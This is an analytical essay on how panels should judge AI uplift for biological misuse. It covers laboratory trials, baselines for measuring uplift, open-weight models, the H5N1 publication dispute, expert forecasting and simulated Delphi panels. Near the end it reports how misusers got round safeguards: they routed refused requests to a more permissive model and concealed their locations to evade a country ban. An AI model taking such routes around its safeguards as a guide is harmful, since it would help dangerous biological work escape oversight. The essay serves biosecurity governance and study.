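The AI group appeared to do better at cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), a task that more people managed. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

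The internet also compared better with AI models in the laboratory than on computer-based tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample free of contamination, which is hard to learn from text. Video was less help with the computer-based tasks, and novices who had only the internet did very badly on them.

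Mistakes are also more serious in the laboratory than in a test, because a wrong reagent can waste days of work. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, AI users came to think that AI was less helpful, while the internet-only group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used AI heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used it little.

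People with more training may gain more from AI models. Hindustan Times reports that, in Anthropic's tests, experts with doctorates who used the company's models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. But every plan still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. An expert is more likely than a novice to notice such an error, so the small effect on novices in Hong and colleagues' trial can't be taken as an upper limit for a graduate student.

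Both trials are already dated. Hindustan Times reports that four new leading models with better biological abilities came out in the six months before Hong and colleagues published. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, says these models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. His team has planned a second trial for later in 2026.

The baseline is also out of date, because few people outside a trial still use the internet without AI. Both teams kept their internet-only groups from using any AI, including the summaries that search engines now show above their results. A company that releases a new model today could argue that the fair comparison is with the chatbots people already have.

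### Fixed and moving baselines

In the following invented series, 10% of attackers succeed at some task without AI, and each new release adds 2 points to what was available just before it:

| Release | Chance of success | Added to what was then available | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | – | – |
| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
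| Third | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Sixth | 22% | 2 points | 12 points |

Suppose each release adds 2 points to attackers' success rate, and a rule restricts any help that adds more than 5. The rule applies from the third release if the baseline is fixed at the start, but never applies if the baseline moves to include everything released so far. If six companies had each made one release, each could truthfully claim to have added only 2 points, although attackers would now succeed more than twice as often as at the start.

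There is a reasonable argument for a moving baseline. If the first five systems remain available and answer freely, restricting the sixth can prevent only the last 2-point increase in the chance of success, and can't bring it back to 10%. The moving baseline is therefore right for estimating what a single refusal would prevent. Estimating how much AI has changed the risk in total requires a fixed baseline, and a company that reports only increases over the moving one can make a growing danger look stable.

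OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling its models' most dangerous capabilities, uses both. OpenAI tracks a type of danger most closely only if it meets five criteria. One is that the harm is "net new", meaning that existing tools without frontier AI could not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, as an example. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In the invented series, the sixth release would therefore be responsible for all 12 points.

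The date doesn't apply to every field. The reference year for research on AI itself is 2024. In cyber security, a model reaches the High level when it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, but OpenAI gives no date for "existing". Evaluators could take it to mean the bottlenecks that remain after earlier models have removed some, in which case the baseline would change over time.

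OpenAI may also lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protection in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, but the last one sets a low standard, because even weak safeguards can be stronger than a careless competitor's.

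The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers a threat only if it meets all five criteria. One criterion, "net new", could exclude harms that were already possible in 2021 and that AI makes more common. The framework's references to scale, cost and type of attacker address much of this objection, since an attack that only states could once afford would count as new if a lone person could now carry it out. A harm that becomes slightly cheaper each year is harder to classify.

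OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for the second of its three tiers of biological and chemical risk. The first tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts. The second tier includes, for example, accurate, detailed help that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. OpenAI therefore considers how easily a person could obtain the information, which is a better test than whether it is public. But the first tier's examples also include step-by-step procedures with specific parameters, which many panels would want to examine more closely.

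A fixed baseline becomes unrealistic over time. A trial can block AI systems, but it can't remove the papers and videos that people have published since 2021, and a panellist can't easily remember what a beginner could find then. OpenAI may also change its baseline date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

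Panels can rate each item against both baselines and write the date, tools and time allowed into the item. If an answer adds a lot to what people could do in 2021 but almost nothing to what they can now learn from rival chatbots, one developer's refusal will achieve little. The risk then needs a rule for all developers or a safeguard elsewhere, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

### When anyone can download the model

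Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. Users can retrain them to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, and the developer can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. These models therefore become a permanent part of the baseline, even for people whom every chatbot company would ban.

Suppose open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and a closed developer releases a new model every four months. In the invented series, an attacker who can use only open models has a 20% chance of success when the sixth closed model appears. If that closed model refused perfectly, his chance would stay at 20%, instead of rising to 22%, until the open models caught up.

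Even a four-month delay may be worthwhile. If criminals make 300 attempts a year, keeping them one release behind prevents two successes in every 100 attempts, or six a year, while 60 or so attacks still succeed. Whether this justifies refusing legitimate users depends on how much damage an attack does. If an attack could kill thousands of people, the four months might also give defenders time to prepare.

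The estimate assumes that every attacker uses the best open model. Some attackers won't know how to run a large model or won't want to pay for the equipment, and they may prefer a familiar chatbot. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and getting round the safeguards where necessary. Refusals by closed models could therefore prevent more than the estimate implies if they are hard to bypass, and less if they are easy.

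A lag measured on general tests may also be wrong for the item the panel is reviewing. An open model that is four months behind in programming could be a year behind in virology, or ahead on a narrow task that someone has trained it for. Before panellists accept that open models already provide the information, somebody should put the question to those models and have an expert check the answers.

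Arguments from public availability can also be circular. The developer of a closed model may relax a rule because an open model already answers the question, and the open model's developer may have released it because closed chatbots were already answering similar questions. If the baseline is fixed at a date, neither developer can cite answers that the other's model began giving after that date.

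### Anchoring on what is public

A panel's estimate of uplift can also depend on the first number or reference point its members see, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, but the median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

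A briefing that begins with "this information is already public" could have a similar effect. Panellists would start from an uplift of zero and might not move far enough away from it. A briefing that begins with one of the alarming conversations from April 2026 could push their estimates upward. Relevant evidence should change an estimate, but the opening of a briefing creates a bias if it changes the estimate more than the evidence justifies.

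Experts may also overestimate what other people can find. A virologist who finds a method in ten minutes already knows its name, which journals to search and which results to ignore. She may not realise how much her search depended on that knowledge. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that experts may also overestimate what beginners can do. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% did. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. An expert who makes this mistake sets the baseline too high and so underestimates uplift.

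Experts sometimes underestimate the baseline too. In the same trial, the researchers had assumed that beginners would need a mentor to learn cell culture, but the internet-only group did much better at it than they had expected. A fixed correction, such as halving every expert's estimate of the baseline, would make some estimates worse, so it is better to measure what beginners can find.

Organisers can do this with a timed search. They give people without laboratory training two hours to answer a question using the internet but no AI, and an expert marks the answers. Expert marking matters because searchers can misjudge whether they found the answer. In the computer-based study, internet-only participants who said they were 100% confident scored only about 35%. Other groups can repeat the search with an open-weight model or with the chatbot that the panel is judging. The organisers can then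 compare the chatbot group's results with a fixed baseline, the internet without AI, and a moving one, the open-weight model.

The searchers should work on a harmless question that is about as obscure as the real one, so that the exercise doesn't teach them anything dangerous. The panel then has to decide whether the two questions are equally hard, which brings back some of the expert judgement that the search was meant to replace. Small searches are also imprecise. If two of ten people find a correct and complete answer, the true share of people who could find one may be from about 3% to 56%. This result is still enough to reject a panellist's claim that almost anyone could find it.

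The order of the ratings matters too. Before panellists see the search results or read that the information is public, each can privately estimate how many beginners would succeed with the answer and how many would succeed without it. The organisers then subtract the estimate without the answer from the estimate with it. Half the panel should make the two estimates in the opposite order, because the first may anchor the second. Panellists then see the search results and may revise their estimates, and the organisers compare the two rounds to see how much the results changed them.

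## Revising the judgements

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reversed its advice on two scientific papers within about three months. Both papers described changes that let the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his to *Science*. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the benefits for medicine and for monitoring birds were too small to justify the risk of misuse.

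The board voted again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, "but not as currently written".

### What changed between the two votes

The board reviewed revised texts in March. Fouchier's new version made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets and said more about the public health benefits, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Members also had new evidence, including a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne, and that knowing them might help health officials recognise risky strains. Kawaoka told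 Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that he thought a better understanding of the benefits had influenced the board.

The plan to withhold details had also run into trouble, because somebody had to pass them on to the scientists and officials who needed them. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on. So in December the board had chosen an option that nobody could carry out. A panel that restricts an answer to verified users makes the same mistake if the developer cannot verify users.

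The six dissenters read the same revised paper but disagreed with the majority about the facts. They thought that Fouchier's data would directly help someone misuse the virus, that his modified viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of the findings soon. Two-thirds of the votes were in favour of the paper, which is below the 75% threshold that many Delphi studies use.

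The texts, the evidence and the prospects for withholding details all changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from the record which of them affected the votes. The board could have found out by voting first on the original papers with the new evidence, and then on the revised papers.

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, criticises the process more than the result. She accepts that the board had to meet in private, but says the secrecy led to leaks and uninformed commentary that members couldn't correct without breaking confidentiality. The director of the institute that had funded both studies was a non-voting member of the board. Ehrlich proposes an independent commission with its own staff and budget, and would limit what a funder may say about research it has paid for. She argues that the funder should have raised the security question when the scientists were planning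 the work, before they had papers to publish. An AI developer can similarly consult a panel before it releases a model or after users have found out what the model will answer.

### What waiting is worth

The board could reverse its December advice because the journals had not yet printed the details. Once *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, the board could not have recalled it. A panel that withholds an answer can still release it later, so withholding can be the better choice even when answering looks worthwhile.

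In an invented example, an answer is worth $10 million a year to researchers for five years. There is a 5% chance that it also gives attackers a step they lack, in which case releasing it causes $300 million of damage. A one-year trial would settle whether it gives attackers that step.

answer now = $50 million − 0.05 × $300 million = $35 million

wait a year = 0.95 × $40 million = $38 million

Waiting is worth $3 million more than answering now, because after the trial the system gives the answer only if it is safe. If the chance of danger were 2%, answering now would be worth $44 million and waiting only $39.2 million. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is just under 4%.

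The calculation assumes that the trial gives a clear result and that the wait ends on time, but waits often overrun. While the board was deliberating, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they ended the pause a year later. Delay also does irreversible harm, since a patient who dies while researchers wait for an answer doesn't benefit when the panel finally allows it. A panel that refuses an answer because of the value of waiting should therefore set a date on which the refusal ends unless the panel renews it.

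If a developer regrets letting a chatbot give an answer, it can stop the chatbot giving it the next day, and only the people who have already asked will have it. A panel could therefore allow, for a trial period, answers that few people want, as long as nobody posts them online. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take it back after release, just as a journal can't take back a printed paper.

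### Reopening a ruling

A panel can't tell which of its rulings a new study affects unless it has written down what each ruling assumes. Take the panel that refused an anonymous user detailed help with a failing virus culture and allowed it for a verified one. Its record might look like this:

| Assumption | Event that reopens the ruling | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The advice helps some beginners past a step that usually stops them | A laboratory trial finds no gain, or a much larger one | Looser or stricter |
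| Account checks keep out most dangerous people | Someone misuses a verified account | Stricter for verified users |
| Some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders | A law makes all of them screen | Looser |
| No open-weight model gives equally good advice | An expert finds one that does | Looser, or a safeguard elsewhere |

The list should include events that would justify loosening a ruling as well as events that would justify tightening it. Otherwise revisions can only add restrictions, and researchers will have no way to get an outdated refusal lifted. Someone other than the developer should decide whether an event has occurred, since the developer may prefer one result. Letting any two panel members reopen an item would be enough.

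A panel should review its ruling after an incident, but not automatically reverse it. If the panel correctly estimated that there would be one serious attempt at misuse every ten years on average, there would be nearly a 10% chance of at least one in the first year, so a single attempt is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. But if the attacker got past a step that the panel thought would stop him, that is strong evidence that its estimate for that step was wrong.

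Members then rate only the items that depend on the failed assumption. If 12 of the 200 items do, rating them takes a few minutes at the pace of medical panels, and most of the work is reading the new evidence. The organisers should mix in a few items that the evidence doesn't affect. If those ratings also fall, members have probably become more cautious in general, perhaps because of the headlines, and the organisers shouldn't attribute the whole change to the evidence.

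Each decision goes into a dated log with the ratings, the evidence and the event that prompted it, and old entries stay in place. The NSABB published a similar record, with the votes and both sides' reasons, so outsiders can still examine its reversal. A log also lets testers check a system's past answers against the rulings that applied at the time.

### Rulings agreed in advance

A panel can save time by deciding beforehand what it will do if a particular event happens. The NSABB did part of this in 2012, when it said that publication of Fouchier's paper would need further consideration if the paper contained information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. That condition only reopens the question, whereas a full conditional ruling also includes the new answer, such as "If a trial finds that beginners with AI succeed at least twice as often as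 beginners without it, anonymous users get general terms only."

Members make a ruling that depends on a future result by rating the item once for each possible result. They do this before anyone knows the result, so a company or a group of scientists can't argue for whichever threshold suits it. The developer can also apply the new ruling on the day the result appears.

An event that should prompt a panel to revise its judgement may go unnoticed. A rule that depends on a model reaching a certain test score works only if somebody gives every new model that test. The event may also come years before anyone expects it, as happened after a survey of experts on biological risk.

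### What experts expected of AI in virology

In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and leading forecasters about thirteen possible AI abilities. Of the 46 experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. The median expert's estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, depended heavily on what AI could do and which safeguards were in place:

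| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the last row, nobody can download the models, which are protected against prompts that bypass their refusals, and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts evidently thought these safeguards together would remove most of the added risk. A new screening law is therefore a reason for a panel to reopen many rulings at once.

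The order of the second and third rows is surprising, because enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus sounds much worse than a high test score, yet its median risk is slightly lower. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a score could do many other things too, or the difference may be too small to mean anything. Either way, numbers like these are better for showing large changes than for setting exact thresholds.

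The experts expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected no model to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A panel that accepted the forecast and planned to review its rulings in 2030 would have been more than four years late.

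### An error in the other direction

It would be easy to conclude that experts always underestimate AI. But a follow-up by the same institute found the opposite error. Before Hong and colleagues had the results of their laboratory trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many beginners would complete the core tasks:

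| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate forecasts, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Respondents to the first survey expected a model to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, while respondents to the second overestimated how much models would help with laboratory work. Shifting every estimate towards faster progress would have improved the first set of forecasts and made the second worse.

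Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants learned the trial results and estimated the risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together. Participants saw each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some of this may be the conformity that Woudenberg found in Delphi studies.

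The participants also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates of the risk. If 25% of beginners with AI succeeded, against 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Hong's team has planned a trial for later in 2026, and a panel could use such figures to set its conditions beforehand.

One reason not to make those conditions fully automatic is that experts may change their minds by the time a condition is met. In the 2025 study, the median expert said that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the best virologists. When Parry and colleagues ran their survey, a model had already done that, yet the median was back at 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, and many of the later group may not have known about the test result. Experts may also take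 a threshold less seriously once a model has passed it, and they might be right to if the model is less useful in a laboratory than they expected from its score. A quick vote to confirm each ruling when its condition is met would catch such changes of mind, and the ruling could apply until the vote.

### When the risky user is a scientist

Incidents can change a panel's view of who is dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes the five biology cases mentioned at the start. The company says that, to its knowledge, no other private company had published evidence of its products' potential misuse for biological weapons.

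| Research | Part played by Claude |
|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | A filter blocked work on the grant application, but Claude later edited texts about the research |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Older, weaker models helped with data analysis and planning |
| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Cataloguing animal venoms, with painkillers as one aim | Claude helped to build the catalogue and software for improving the molecules |
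| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Claude helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It withheld the names of countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help.

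Safeguards on Anthropic's earlier models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Many security specialists have similar users in mind. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts saw the chief danger in AI's help for less-skilled groups and states. A panel that thinks this way will treat a doctorate and a university post as signs of safety. The scientists in Anthropic's cases did have expertise, but it also makes a person better able to use a dangerous answer.

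A scientist's stated purpose may be sincere and still mislead. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic science or defence. If such a researcher applied for verified access today, she could answer every question about her purpose honestly.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Its filters deliberately let the venom and toxin research through, because the same work can lead to medicines and the text of a request doesn't reveal the user's intent. The users had concealed their locations to get round Anthropic's ban on serving their countries, so a check on their institutions would probably have turned them away. The cases are therefore evidence against trusting people because of their training,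 but they provide little evidence about programmes that also check the institution and keep records of use.

A panel that has ruled "everything" for verified users should rate those items again with a fuller description of the user. Members need to know whether the institution also does military research, who can review the conversations, and whether access covers one project or all of the scientist's work. Someone must also decide which countries and institutions to trust, which is largely a political question. Excluding every institution linked to a hostile state would mostly stop harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with such institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

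The cases also weaken the assumption that a refusal stops a determined user from getting help. The mosquito-borne virus researchers used a platform that sent requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. The bird-flu case is more encouraging, because the filters confined that researcher to weaker models, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help.

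Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would prevent biological threats as they might prevent cyber attacks. He considers specialised design software more important, and says it has improved fast. In 2022 about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind a target worked, but by 2025 the best methods succeeded about half the time. If he is right, panels should reopen their rulings on chatbots too when a result shows that design software has improved, because a chatbot that explains how to use the software then becomes more helpful to an attacker, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed.

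### Keeping pace with new models

Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, leading models with better biological abilities were coming out about every six weeks. At that rate, two or three would appear during the three to four months a three-round Delphi study takes. BioTIER also found that a system's refusal rate can change by many points within weeks, even though the ruling it is supposed to follow stays the same.

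Most of those months go into recruiting experts, preparing the evidence and waiting for replies. A standing panel would avoid much of this, because its members would already know the items and have a log of the assumptions to check. It might be able to re-rate a dozen items within two weeks of a new model's release. Until the new ratings are ready, the developer would need a rule such as answering only in general terms on any item whose assumptions the new model appears to break. The panel could review its judgements about acceptable risk once a year, since these should change less often than estimates of what a model can do.

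Language models could make the factual estimates faster still. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the whole panel with a model, which they told to play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The simulated experts went through the usual Delphi rounds, and another instance of the model wrote the anonymous summaries.

The researchers first tested the method on numbers they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a cyber security benchmark, showed the panel how other systems had done, and asked it to estimate the missing score in a single round. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the correlation between estimates and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) on three benchmarks. The estimates were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing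 the average of the other scores. When the researchers concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations largely vanished, which suggests the estimates relied on prior information about the systems, not just on patterns in the numbers.

On one benchmark, the estimates were least accurate for systems that outperformed every system the panel had been shown. This is a serious weakness for revising rulings, because a new leading model is often better than all earlier ones. The panellists were also overconfident, as the true score fell within their stated ranges only 39% to 80% of the time.

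Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. Agreement was weakest on the questions for which a developer would most want a second opinion. On Murray and colleagues' question about malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for numbers of attackers and attempts, on which the humans had also disagreed most. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, the models' median contribution to sea level for 2050 under strong warming was about half the human one, and for 2300 the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

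The method's main attraction is that anyone can rerun it. When the researchers added observations made after the original ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts had misread a question about the size of ransoms, and clearer wording brought their estimates much closer to the human experts' estimates. Organisers could likewise use a simulated panel to find ambiguous questions before they take up real experts' time. After each new model release, they could also rerun the estimates behind every ruling and ask the human panel to review any that had changed.

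The opinions of five simulated experts are not independent, however. In the first round of the ransomware study, different experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same expert played by different models differed by 4.8. After they had seen the summary, the difference between experts fell to 0.5, but the difference between models hardly changed. Organisers who want a realistic sense of the uncertainty should therefore use models from several companies and keep the first-round answers.

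*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report published in September, says that simulated experts could replace or supplement human ones, and that the simulated experts should go through a structured process such as Delphi. It still rates human specialists as the most valid source of estimates, although they are scarce. The virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial show that specialists need checking as well.

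Neither source tests whether language models can decide what an AI system may answer. Lorenz and Fritz offer their method only for estimating stated quantities from supplied evidence, and there is no benchmark score for checking a ruling on what is acceptable. Because developers train their models to follow company policy on which questions to answer, a panel of those models might also repeat the policy it was supposed to review.
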